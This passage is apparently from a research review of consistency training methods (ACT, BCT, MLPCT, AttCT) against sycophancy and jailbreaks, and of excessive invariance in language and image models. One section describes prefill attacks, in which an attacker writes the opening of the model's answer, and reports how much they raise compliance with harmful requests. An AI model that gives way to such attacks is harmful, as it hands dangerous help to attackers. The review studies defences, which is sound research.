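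Copying activations at all positions worked, but training the model to match them at all positions led to what Irpan and colleagues call "divergent behavior", which they don't describe further. Mismatched positions would explain this more simply than collapse would. In the copying test, Irpan and colleagues padded the shorter prompt on the left to make the lengths equal. If they aligned the training prompts the same way, the words "I'm fairly sure it's harmless" would be matched with padding in the clean prompt, and the loss would push the model to represent ordinary words as if they were padding. Copying mismatched activations does no lasting harm because it affects only one run, whereas training changes the weights that process every prompt.

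Restricting the loss to the shared closing tokens made training more stable. Nobody has published the effective rank of the representations in the unstable runs, or how similar those representations were for different prompts. The unstable runs therefore show that matching activations can break a model, but not that collapse was the cause.

### How differently ACT and BCT change a model

ACT and BCT worked about equally well on Gemma 3 4B, raising the share of cases in which the model avoided sycophancy from 62% to 73% with ACT and 74% with BCT. To test whether the two methods had the same effect inside the model, Irpan and colleagues tracked each method's loss while training the model with the other. ACT's loss, the distance between activations, rose during BCT, and ACT barely lowered BCT's cross-entropy loss.

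This suggests that a model can learn to answer two prompts alike without representing them alike, in which case training on outputs would do less to make representations similar than training on activations does. But the reference point weakens this inference. Irpan and colleagues describe the comparison as one between losses, and ACT's loss measures the distance to the frozen original model's activations on the clean prompt. BCT can move all of a model's activations away from the original's, which would increase that distance even if the trained model's own clean and wrapped activations were moving closer together. Comparing the trained model's activations on both prompts would show whether they were.

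Gautam and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 4B with two more methods, MLPCT, which matches feed-forward states, and AttCT, which matches attention weights. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT lowered one another's losses, while BCT lowered mainly its own. They then measured the direction in which each method had moved the activations:

Δ = average over prompts of [ h(trained model) − h(original model) ]

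Both models read the same prompts, and h is the activation at the last token before the answer. Averaging the change in h over many prompts leaves the part the prompts share. At layer 13, the directions for ACT, MLPCT and AttCT had an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the feed-forward output. A random direction of the same length scored near zero, and a model with ordinary instruction tuning scored well below the three methods.

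Gautam and colleagues also fitted one linear map to all three methods together, to predict the change in a layer's feed-forward output from the change in its attention output. The map fitted well, whereas the same procedure explained only 20% of the variation for ordinary instruction tuning. In another test, they copied a single activation at layer 26 from the ACT-trained model into the original one. This recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where the original model had followed the wrong suggestion and the trained model had not.

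In a further test, Gautam and colleagues pushed activations along a method's direction at one layer, then subtracted the resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer. The effect on the answer disappeared almost entirely for all four methods, and they conclude that the residual stream carries the effect. This result is less informative than it seems, because each layer gets its input from the residual stream, so removing the change there would remove the effect whatever the training had done.

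BCT's direction was nearly unrelated to the other three at layer 13 and partly opposed to them in the feed-forward output of layer 28, where the cosine similarities were between −0.22 and −0.45. Gautam and colleagues interpret this to mean that BCT makes a different correction, but in their own results BCT hardly corrected this model. A wrong suggestion raised the rate at which the model gave the suggested answer by 0.520 before BCT and 0.524 after it, compared with 0.001 after ACT. If the analysis used the same trained models, BCT's direction may differ from the others partly because BCT had hardly changed the model's behaviour. The experiment by Irpan and colleagues is better evidence that there are two ways to reach the same behaviour, because both methods reduced sycophancy in it.

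If ACT, MLPCT and AttCT make nearly the same change, combining them should help little. Gautam and colleagues tried pairs of these methods on three models, either alternating them or applying one after the other, and the combinations rarely beat the better single method. Irpan and colleagues combined ACT with BCT on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jailbreaks succeeded 6.6% of the time after the combined training and 5.7% after BCT alone. They suspect that BCT's much larger gradient outweighed ACT's.

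### Why a concentrated change is not a low-rank representation

A single direction shared by three methods may sound like dimensional collapse. But the direction describes how activations changed, whereas effective rank describes how many directions they occupy. Suppose the representations of a set of prompts average to zero and vary equally along four directions, which gives an effective rank of 4. Training then changes them along only one of those directions:

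| Change along one direction | Average shift | Effective rank afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to every prompt's value | 5 | 4 |
| Set every prompt's value to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Multiply every prompt's value by 10 | 0 | 2.2 |

Adding a constant shifts all the representations equally, so the model loses no distinction between prompts. Setting the values along one direction to zero erases that direction. Multiplying them by 10 erases nothing but makes that direction account for most of the variation. The average shift is large in the first case, which is harmless, and zero in the other two, where effective rank falls. An analysis of average shifts, like that of Gautam and colleagues, therefore can't detect or rule out this sort of collapse.

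There is some reason to think that a model could cancel much of a wrapper's effect without losing dimensions in its representations. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied how a model's representations of the same texts or images change when the instruction changes, such as from "Are there people?" to "How many people?" They used three language models and three vision-language models, none of them trained for consistency. For each pair of instructions, they looked for the simplest map from one set of representations to the other. Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling explained much of the change, and none of these alters effective rank. Applying this result to wrappers assumes that added text has a similar effect to a new instruction.

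When Cheng and Kriegeskorte applied those simple maps inside the model, however, its behaviour moved only part of the way towards what the new instruction would have produced. Only a general linear map, which can stretch some directions and mix others, almost fully produced the structure that the new task required. Training a model to cancel the effect of added text could therefore also change the shape of its representations, including their effective rank.

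These experiments updated the models in ways that limit some kinds of damage. Gautam and colleagues mostly used adapters of rank 8, which can remove at most eight directions from the output of any one weight matrix. Such an update can still lower effective rank by strengthening a few directions, as in the last row of the table, and the effects of many layers can add up. Irpan and colleagues updated only the attention blocks. In a post about their work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say that full fine-tuning might give better or worse results. It might also cause more or less collapse.

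### What the MLPCT and AttCT ablations measured

Gautam and colleagues ran an ablation of MLPCT, changing one part of the method at a time to see which parts matter. They trained Gemma 3 4B on 4,000 sycophancy prompts and measured the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often a model gives a certain answer when the prompt suggests it. The rate was 0.532 before training. It fell to 0.070 with cosine distance as the loss, 0.164 with squared error, and 0.358 with normalised squared error.

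Gautam and colleagues say that normalising the vectors destroyed useful differences in size between active and inactive features. This explanation is doubtful, because cosine distance ignores the lengths of vectors too and gave the best result. For two vectors u and v of length 1 with an angle θ between them,

‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

If the normalisation set each vector's length to 1, the two losses should differ only by a constant factor, and that factor may be the problem. Averaging the squared error over thousands of vector entries would make the loss thousands of times smaller, perhaps too small to train the model well, although some optimisers largely cancel such a difference. Whatever the cause, the model remained biased because training changed it too little, which is not what one would expect from collapse.

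MLPCT worked best when the loss covered all layers. The biased reasoning rate was 0.092 when the loss covered only the last half of the layers and 0.108 when it covered only the last quarter. For AttCT, applying the loss to the last quarter alone brought the rate on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, below 0.001. Fewer layers would then be directly trained to match, so AttCT may be able to reduce sycophancy with less risk to early representations. The ablations don't test this because they measured bias, not the variety of representations.

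Early AttCT runs produced incoherent text, but Gautam and colleagues later traced this to an unrelated bug, so it is not evidence of collapse. Before they found the bug, the incoherence looked like a sign that matching attention had damaged the model. They responded by interleaving the consistency training with general instruction data, on which a penalty kept the model's predictions close to the original model's.

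After fixing the bug, Gautam and colleagues tested how much the anchor of interleaved general data reduced the benefit of AttCT. On held-out prompts, the biased reasoning rate fell from 0.436 before training to 0.023 after AttCT alone. With general data interleaved at a ratio of 0.1, the rate was 0.102, which erased about a fifth of the improvement. At a ratio of 10 it was 0.279, which erased more than half. They conclude that the general data interfered with the consistency signal instead of stabilising it.

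The same trade-off appeared in the two-feature example, where tying representations to their old values preserved register but weakened invariance. An anchor of this kind is meant to protect abilities that the consistency data don't exercise, but the AttCT ablation measured only sycophancy. It therefore shows how much the anchor worsened sycophancy scores, but not what the anchor preserved.

### Pressure that comes after the prompt

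Matching activations on the prompt can't work if the misleading text comes after the prompt. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is how to", and the model continues from there. In this kind of language model, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position, so the activations on the prompt are identical with and without the attacker's words. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT therefore start with a loss of zero, which leaves nothing for training to correct.

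BCT compares predictions at the positions of the attacker's words, where the attack has its effect. Gautam and colleagues measured how much a prefill increases compliance with harmful requests. BCT reduced this increase from 52 percentage points to zero on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36 to zero on Gemma 3 27B. Gautam and colleagues also added a small loss on examples of refusals to keep the model from "collapsing into a uniform compliance pattern". This collapse would be in the model's outputs, and they don't say whether it would have occurred without the extra loss.

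Matching activations is also difficult in long conversations. Gautam and colleagues had a simulated user reject Gemma 3 27B's answers for 20 turns, after which many of its replies expressed distress. The original question comes before all the rejections, so its activations are the same with or without them. They therefore extended the matching to the latest answer and rejection, but those have no counterpart in the clean prompt, which contains only the question. The invariance loss fell smoothly during training, but the model's behaviour didn't become more stable. On everyday requests, the share of highly distressed replies at turn 20 rose from 62% to between 85% and 90%, depending on the method. Ordinary instruction tuning also raised it, to 78%, so the matching probably explains only part of the increase.

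Training on prefills also damaged some models. Gautam and colleagues report that MLPCT alone lowered performance and that the models struggled to stay coherent, though they give no score for this. After they added BCT and a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.592 on a general test, almost the same as the original model's 0.594. ACT reduced the score to 0.506. The results label this test MMLU, but the caption names a different measure. After ACT, the prefill attack raised Gemma 3 27B's compliance by 80 percentage points, up from 36.

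These changes are hard to reconcile with a loss of zero, which would have left the weights unchanged. Gautam and colleagues don't identify the cause, but tiny rounding differences between the clean and wrapped runs may have produced tiny gradients, which some optimisers scale up into full-sized updates. If so, the damage came from noise in the training rather than from pressure to represent different prompts alike.

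## When prompts that need different answers are treated as the same

Excessive invariance can occur without dimensional collapse. Suppose the representations of many coding requests vary equally along 100 directions, one of which separates requests for the largest value from those for the smallest. If training erases that direction, the model can no longer distinguish "maximum" from "minimum", but effective rank falls only from 100 to 99, or stays at 100 if an irrelevant feature takes its place. Researchers therefore have to test for excessive invariance by comparing the model's answers to prompts that should get different ones.

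### The limit on accuracy

Suppose two prompts have the same representation, and the rest of the model reads nothing else. The model must then treat both prompts identically. Let q be the share of these prompts that need answer A, while the other 1 − q need answer B. If the model gives A with probability r and B otherwise, its expected accuracy is

rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

This is a weighted average of q and 1 − q, so it can't exceed max(q, 1 − q). A more powerful decoder wouldn't help, because the representation doesn't contain the information the decoder would need.

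The model reaches the limit by always giving the more common answer. If 90% of the prompts ask for the maximum, it gets those right and every request for the minimum wrong. The limit is lowest, at 50%, when the two prompts are equally common.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove a general lower bound on the error of networks whose output never changes under a chosen transformation. They group together all inputs that the transformation turns into one another. The best such network gives each group its most probable label, so its error is the total probability of the inputs with any other label. In one of their examples, two inputs in a group have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and the remaining inputs cause no conflict, so the error is at least 0.3. Similarly, a half-turn leaves a handwritten 0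 or 8 unchanged but turns a 6 into a 9, so a network that ignores half-turns can't get both 6 and 9 right.

Consistency training is less strict, because its loss pushes representations together without forcing them to be identical. If they stay slightly apart, a later layer may still separate them. The limit also doesn't apply to Activation Consistency Training (ACT) as long as the model can attend to the differing tokens that ACT leaves unmatched.

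### How a rising average can hide the loss

Suppose a trainer wrongly labels 3% of the training pairs as equivalent, and the model starts with 80% accuracy on every kind of prompt. Training raises accuracy to 83% on the correctly paired prompts and lowers it to 50% on the others, which is the limit for two equally common prompts. If the test has the same mix, the new average is

0.97 × 83% + 0.03 × 50% ≈ 82%

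The trainer sees average accuracy rise by two points, although accuracy on the affected prompts has fallen by 30. If those prompts had improved like the rest, the average would have been 83%, so the wrong pairs lower it by only one point. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard error at this accuracy is about 1.2 points, which is enough to hide that loss. Training would still raise the average as long as fewer than about 9% of the pairs were wrong. These figures are invented, but they show why a trainer should test prompts that look alike and need different answers, and should report the result separately.

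### Changing an image without changing its classification

The two results that established the idea come from image recognition. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can run backwards to reconstruct an image exactly from its final activations. The classifier uses only a small part of those activations to determine the class (10 numbers for handwritten digits and 1,000 for ImageNet photographs) and ignores the rest.

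Jacobsen and colleagues took the class part from one image and the ignored part from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one, yet the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. This worked for almost any image. The network performed about as well as ResNet18, a standard network, with an ImageNet error of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A similar attack on ResNet152, which can't run backwards, matched the class scores approximately.

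The paper's abstract describes this as changing an image's content without changing "the hidden activations", but in the reversible network only the activations that the classifier reads stay the same. The others must change, because no two images share a full set of activations. The network therefore loses no information but is still excessively invariant. A second classifier, trained on the activations that the original ignored, recognised the class better than the original did. Probing the full set of activations would have shown that the information was present, but not that the network ignored it when choosing a class.

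Nobody had trained these networks to be robust. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute their excessive invariance to ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the relevant evidence. They tested this with digit images in which the position of one added pixel revealed the class. An ordinary network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. Penalising class information in the part that the classifier ignored reduced the reversible network's error on these test images from 57% to 35%. Since excessive invariance can arise without any invariance objective, a fair test of consistency training has to measure it before and after training.

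### How robustness training made image models worse

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that robustness training can increase excessive invariance. They studied models designed to keep their classification of a handwritten digit when each pixel, measured from 0 to 1, changes by at most ε. Their attack turned one digit into another while staying within that limit. An automated version looked for the closest image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered images by hand.

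Forty people labelled the results. With ε = 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of this size. On the automated examples, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, its agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but it counts the original label as the right answer even when the image now shows another digit.

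The undefended network did better than the robust ones. On automatically generated examples that had changed people's judgments at ε = 0.4, it agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one of the most robust models. Training against larger changes lowered agreement. A model trained with ε = 0.2 was also more vulnerable than the undefended one to attacks beyond its training range, at ε = 0.3 or more.

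Tramèr and colleagues trace the trade-off to a mismatch between the distance used in training and the similarity that matters for the task. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take an image x and let x₂ be the closest image that shows a different digit, at distance ε* from x. Because of the mismatch, some image x₁ shows the same digit as x but is further away than x₂.
2. If the model is robust only up to ε*, it may still misclassify x₁, so it is too sensitive.
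3. If the model is robust beyond ε*, it must give x₂ the same label as x, so it is too invariant.

No choice of ε prevents both errors. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance without this mismatch is as hard as solving the task itself, because with such a distance anyone could classify each new image by copying its nearest neighbour's label.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the damage, because the test set contains no images like x₂. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple dataset. The feature that defines the class is +0.5 or −0.5, and a second feature, which is +1 or −1, has the same sign in nearly all the collected data. Changes of up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A model can therefore be robust to these changes and score highly by relying on the second feature alone.

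The result concerns classifications, not representations. Tramèr and colleagues cite a contrasting finding by Engstrom and colleagues that images of different classes with nearly identical final-layer activations are hard to find in robust models. Greater invariance in a model's answers therefore doesn't prove that its representations have merged.

### How far the argument carries over to text

Text has no obvious equivalent of the pixel limit, and counting changed words would be a poor substitute, as the ibuprofen prompts showed. But consistency training uses a set of prompt variants rather than a distance, so a trainer can include a complete rewording and leave out a one-word change that reverses the meaning. The dilemma of Tramèr and colleagues arises from using a single threshold for every case, so it doesn't automatically apply to a well-chosen set.

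The dilemma comes back if the trainer selects variants by a similarity score. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had graduate-level experts make two small edits, separately, to each of 279 competition problems. One edit preserved the solution method and the other made it fail, but both changed the answer. They then used a text-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to search for each edited problem's original. A search scored 1 if the original came first, 1/2 if second, and so on. The average was 0.995 for the edits that kept the method and 0.986 for the others. A filter based on these vectors could therefore easily accept pairs with different answers, although the test didn't include true paraphrases for comparison.

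Correct training pairs don't determine how the model will treat other edits. If every one-word change in training preserves the meaning, the model might learn to ignore all one-word changes. This is a reasonable worry because invariance spread beyond the trained limit in experiments on handwritten digits, but those used small image models.

### From changed questions to synonym training

Language models ignored meaningful changes in a question's wording well before anyone trained chat models for consistency. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reported that question-answering systems relied on a few words and gave little weight to others that mattered. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) studied the problem in BERT, a text-encoding model that answered questions about short passages or marked them as unanswerable. It was asked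 what Fort Caroline was renamed after the Spanish attack, and correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

Welbl and colleagues searched for such substitutions automatically and counted a success only if the model became more confident in its old answer. By swapping names, they succeeded on 54.7% of the questions the model had tried to answer. They inspected 100 successes and judged 84% to be valid questions that needed a different answer or had none. The search could try thousands of versions of each question, so the success rate measures how often a harmful edit exists, not how often the model ignores a random one. But even a single substitution chosen from 32 candidates worked on 34% of questions.

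Training on altered questions labelled as unanswerable, a remedy for excessive invariance, cut the success rate to 18.9%. The overall F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, stayed at 76.5, but this average again hid a loss for one group. F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable questions and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable ones.

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested whether training a text model to ignore harmless changes makes it ignore important ones. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A method called SAFER randomly replaced words with supposed synonyms during training. They then attacked the models with synonyms, which should leave the judgement unchanged, and with antonyms, which should usually change it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

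| Model | Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% |

BERT's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, from 84.0% to 83.8%. The same trade-off appeared when the models had to recognise duplicate questions. For negation (adding or removing "not"), the models showed a trade-off on duplicate questions but no significant one on sentence pairs.

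Chen and colleagues also tested a milder kind of robustness training, and the results weaken the case that the trade-off is unavoidable. On sentence pairs, the training reduced BERT's synonym failures from 36.6% to 21.7% without increasing its antonym failures, which stood at 56.5%. On duplicate questions, antonym failures fell from 44.9% to 36.3%. The damage may therefore depend on how strongly the training pushes the model to ignore wording, or on which variants the trainer uses. SAFER took its synonyms from word vectors learned from context, where opposites can lie close together, so some of the pairs it treated as synonyms may have been opposites.

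Newer models still miss meaningful edits. On mathematics problems edited so that the old method no longer worked, o1-mini's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.5%, though partly because the edited problems are also harder. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% to applying a memorised approach. One original problem was to find the probability that three people chosen from a round table of ten were sitting together. The edit added a requirement about the order in which they were chosen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the edited problem as the original and answered 1/12 instead of 1/36.

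In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models 50 programming problems and changed pivotal words, for example from "max" to "min". They ran each resulting program on the original problem's tests and assumed that a program that still passed had ignored the edit. Only 54% of the programs failed, which they interpret as adapting to the new request. This measure is rough because a broken program also counts as adapted, and up to ten edits could accumulate in one problem. The original function name also stayed in the prompt. If that name still mentions the maximum, a model could reasonably read "min" as a mistake, and programs failed the old tests more often when the name was hidden.

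None of these experiments with newer models compares a model before and after consistency training. They show that models can already treat prompts that need different answers as the same, and even correct consistency training could make this worse.

### What a correct equivalence relation demands

In principle, the conflict comes from pairing prompts that need different answers, not from invariance training itself. The error bound of Wang and colleagues is zero when all the inputs in each group need the same output. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) similarly distinguishes symmetries that contradict the task, which necessarily harm learning, from correct ones, which reflect the task's structure. Pres and colleagues' definition of paraphrase consistency assumes that the transformation preserves the meaning of the request. In practice,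 such transformations are difficult to find.

Chen and colleagues offer some experimental support for the reply. They pulled the representations of synonym variants towards the original and pushed those of antonym variants away. Compared with ordinary training, the better version of this method reduced BERT's antonym failures on sentence pairs from 57.5% to 34.3% and its synonym failures from 36.6% to 25.7%, with slightly higher accuracy. But SAFER had reduced synonym failures to 10.6%, so the method gave up some of the robustness to synonyms that one-sided training can achieve.

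A correct relation doesn't have to cover every prompt. Finding a perfect distance is provably as hard as solving the task, but that proof is about a distance that works for all inputs. A trainer can use only pairs that are clearly safe to treat as the same, though the model will then be less robust to the wordings left out. Even changes to spacing or spelling are safe only for tasks whose answers don't depend on them.

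Equivalence also carries over from one pair to the next. A hurried judge might accept "List three risks" and "List two or three risks" as equivalent, then accept "List two or three risks" and "List a few risks". At zero loss, all three prompts would have the same representation, although nobody had paired the first with the last. A single wrong pair can merge much larger groups in this way. Suppose the training data contains every pair among ten wordings of the request for three risks, every pair among ten wordings of the request for a few, and one mistaken pair across the groups. One of the 91 pairs is wrong, about 1%, but at zero loss all 20 prompts have the same representation. The 3% example may therefore understate the damage, because it assumed that wrong pairs affect only their own prompts.

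*When Protection Overrides Consequences* used a language model to paraphrase 285 prompts. Each paraphrase had to pass four checks: same meaning, same task constraints, natural English, and a substantial change of wording. Of the 285, 262 passed. The researchers also inspected 50 paraphrases themselves and found no change of meaning. This is careful work for an evaluation, but it can't exclude an error rate of 3%. If eight of the 262 accepted paraphrases had changed the meaning, a random sample of 50 would have included none of them about 18% of the time.

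## Tasks in which spelling, word order and style carry the answer

Some requests are about wording itself. For example, a model trained to ignore typos may fail to notice them when a user asks which words in a sentence are misspelt. In such tasks, even a prompt variant that is harmless almost everywhere else can cause excessive invariance. The table pairs prompts that a trainer might treat as equivalent because they differ only by a typo, a paraphrase or a few words.

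| Task | First prompt | Second prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking spelling | List the misspelt words in "I received it." | List the misspelt words in "I recieved it." | None; "recieved" |
| Counting letters | How many r's are in "strawberry"? | How many r's are in "strawbery"? | 3; 2 |
| Judging paraphrases | Does "The dog chased the cat" mean "The cat was chased by the dog"? | Does "The dog chased the cat" mean "The dog was chased by the cat"? | Yes; no |
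| Editing with the tone kept | Punctuate: "hey wheres my parcel" | Punctuate: "hello could you tell me where my parcel is" | A casual question; a polite one |
| Translating register | Put into German: "Can you help me, mate?" | Put into German: "Can you help me, sir?" | Informal "du"; formal "Sie" |
| Quoting exactly | Quote the witness, who said "We was robbed." | Quote the witness, who said "We were robbed." | "We was robbed."; "We were robbed." |
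| Obeying a format | Name the capital of France. | Name the capital of France in capital letters. | Paris; PARIS |

Suppose a trainer uses the spelling pair for Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT). The model's correct answer to the first prompt, that no word is misspelt, becomes the target for the second, so the model learns to report no mistakes in a sentence that contains one. The same typo would make a good training pair if the prompts asked for a summary of the sentence. It would also work if they asked for the corrected sentence, since the answer to both prompts should then be "I received it."

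In most rows, the problem comes from changing the text the instruction applies to. A trainer could avoid it by varying only the instruction, for example by misspelling "List" and leaving the quoted sentence alone. This doesn't help with the format row, where the changed words are part of the instruction. It also fails when a prompt shows the desired format through examples. If the example answers are tables and the trainer rewrites them as sentences but keeps the old target, the model learns to ignore the format it was shown.

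No list of safe paraphrases would work for every task. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, notes that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are close to equivalent in many settings, but disliking chihuahuas is different from disliking dogs. He proposes labelling paraphrases by the kind of change they make, not only as equivalent or not. Models trained with these labels identified duplicate questions better than models trained on yes-or-no labels. In consistency training, such labels would let a trainer allow changes of register in arithmetic problems and exclude them from translation tasks.

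### How well models handle spelling to begin with

Language models had trouble with letters before anyone trained them to ignore typos. Most process text as whole tokens, which don't directly show the letters in a word. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports results for ten models on CUTE, a test of spelling and of editing words letter by letter. Five scored at least 99.2% on each of six tasks, including inserting, deleting and swapping characters. The other five scored between 3.2% and 18% on swapping and between 52% and 82% on plain spelling. The high scores presumably belong to the models that process text byte by byte. A poor score on letter tasks after consistency training is therefore little evidence that the training caused the problem, unless the model's earlier score is also known.

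Developers may also have trained models on the best-known letter question, how many r's are in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) found that in November 2025 the leading chatbots could answer it but still failed on slight variations. Gemini, for example, failed when the word was given an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The examples were hand-picked and the models have since been replaced, but the failures show why a test should use words that are unlikely to be in the training data.

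A model can identify the intended word and still be sensitive to how it was spelt. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared people's and language models' social impressions of unconventional spellings. The ratings from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were closest to people's. All the models tested were also good at giving the standard spelling, although they sometimes chose another plausible word, such as "wild" for "wld" when the writer meant "would".

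What to match in training matters when a model must ignore a misspelling in some tasks and use it in others. A loss on outputs can train the model to give the same answer to a misspelt arithmetic problem without preventing it from representing the misspelling. A loss on activations penalises any trace of the misspelling at the matched positions, even if it would not have affected the answer.

### The measured cost of ignoring typos

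Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, measured what a text classifier loses when it can't distinguish a word from its typos. Their method replaces every word with a code before classification, so that a word and its typos get the same code. It predates today's chat models and uses no invariance loss.

The assumed attacker can make one typo in each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but must leave the first and last letters unchanged. Two words conflict if the same typo could have come from either. "Recieve", for example, could be "receive" with two letters swapped or "relieve" with one letter replaced. If the two words have different codes, the typo can share a code with only one of them, and the attacker can use it to change the classifier's input.

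The safest solution gives the same code to all words connected by a chain of shared typos. "Receive" and "relieve" then become indistinguishable, even when the user spells both correctly. Jones and colleagues call resistance to typos stability and the preservation of differences between words fidelity, and define them as

stability = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

fidelity = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of the word w, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes its typos can receive. The vector v(w) has a 1 in w's position and zeros elsewhere, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over all words that share w's code. Giving every word the same code maximises stability, and giving every word its own code maximises fidelity.

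A second version of the method balances fidelity and stability. It starts with each word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union most increases γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability, until no merger increases this sum. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3.

This rule harms rare words most, because merging a rare word with a common one barely lowers fidelity. From the definition, merging two words with frequencies ρ₁ and ρ₂ lowers fidelity by 2ρ₁ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂). If each word makes up 1% of the text, the loss is 0.01. If one makes up 1% and the other 0.01%, the loss is about 0.0002, or fifty times less. The classifier then learns to treat the shared code as the common word, and does worse on sentences containing the rare one.

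Jones and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on six language-understanding tasks, with these average results:

| System | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with the safest codes | 72.7% | 70.6% |
| BERT with balanced codes | 76.1% | 73.4% |

The balanced codes lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on text without typos and raised it by 66.8 points under attack. The attack in the table is a limited search, but the codes leave so few distinct inputs that Jones and colleagues could check nearly every possibility. Against the worst typos, the balanced version was still 71.3% accurate. The safest codes did worse than the balanced ones even under attack, because they had merged too many words for the classifier to work well.

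Accuracy fell by 15.5 points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but by only 3.9 and 6.3 points on the two tasks that involve recognising paraphrases. One possible reason is that a word shared by both sentences has the same code in each, so the classifier can still match them. Jones and colleagues left out CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, because its scoring method didn't suit their analysis, so the average excludes the task in the collection that depends most on form. None of the six tasks tests spelling either. The loss there would be severe, because a classifier that receives only codes can't distinguish "recieve" from "receive".

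A method loses more fidelity when it has to merge more real words. When the attacker could only reorder a word's inner letters, the safest codes gave a guaranteed accuracy of 81.4%, not far below ordinary BERT's 86.2% on clean text. Few pairs of English words, such as "form" and "from", differ only in the order of their inner letters. Letter case is similar. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) found that embedding models hardly reacted to changes of case if their tokenizers ignored it, while case-sensitive models often failed to retrieve the right text. Ignoring case is a simple solution for most searches, but it removes the difference between "Apple" the company and "apple" the fruit.

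### Negation and word order in recent embedding models

Embedding models are a useful comparison because their training often pulls texts with the same meaning together. Many of them handle negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that, even in a simple example, most general-purpose text embeddings rate a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), which tests embeddings with controlled edits, negation confused a model 29% of the time, compared with about 9% for replacing a word with a broader term.

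In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a working system that uses such vectors to compare a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The system raised no alarm for any of the 15 faithful rewrites or the 56 edits that changed the meaning. One of those edits replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

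The two worst categories were changes of quantity and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". In one of the two test sets, every weakened instruction scored as more similar to the original than any faithful rewrite. This adds to the evidence from edited mathematics problems that a similarity score is a poor way to choose prompt variants.

Frias also shows that such results can understate what the vectors contain. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. In his data, a typical reversal shared 72% of its vocabulary with the original, and a full paraphrase only 6%. A test that compares the two therefore mostly measures shared words. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the best two encoders ranked them correctly in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where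 guessing would give 50%. The encoder in the audited system did about as well as guessing. These percentages are rough because his sets contained only ten pairs per condition, all written within one project.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) also found negation encoded in the vectors of models that embed images and captions separately and then compare them. Adding "not" to a concept shifted its vector by 31% of the vector's length, in a broadly similar direction for different concepts, but the similarity score reflected the negation poorly.

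Negation also depends on word order, which determines which word is negated. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested this in models that search for sounds by description. Moving the negation, as in changing "a dog but no rain" to "rain but no dog", should produce a very different vector. But WAVE-7B's vectors mostly reflected which sounds the text mentioned. The two versions had a similarity of 0.90, almost the same as the 0.91 for a description that only listed the sounds.

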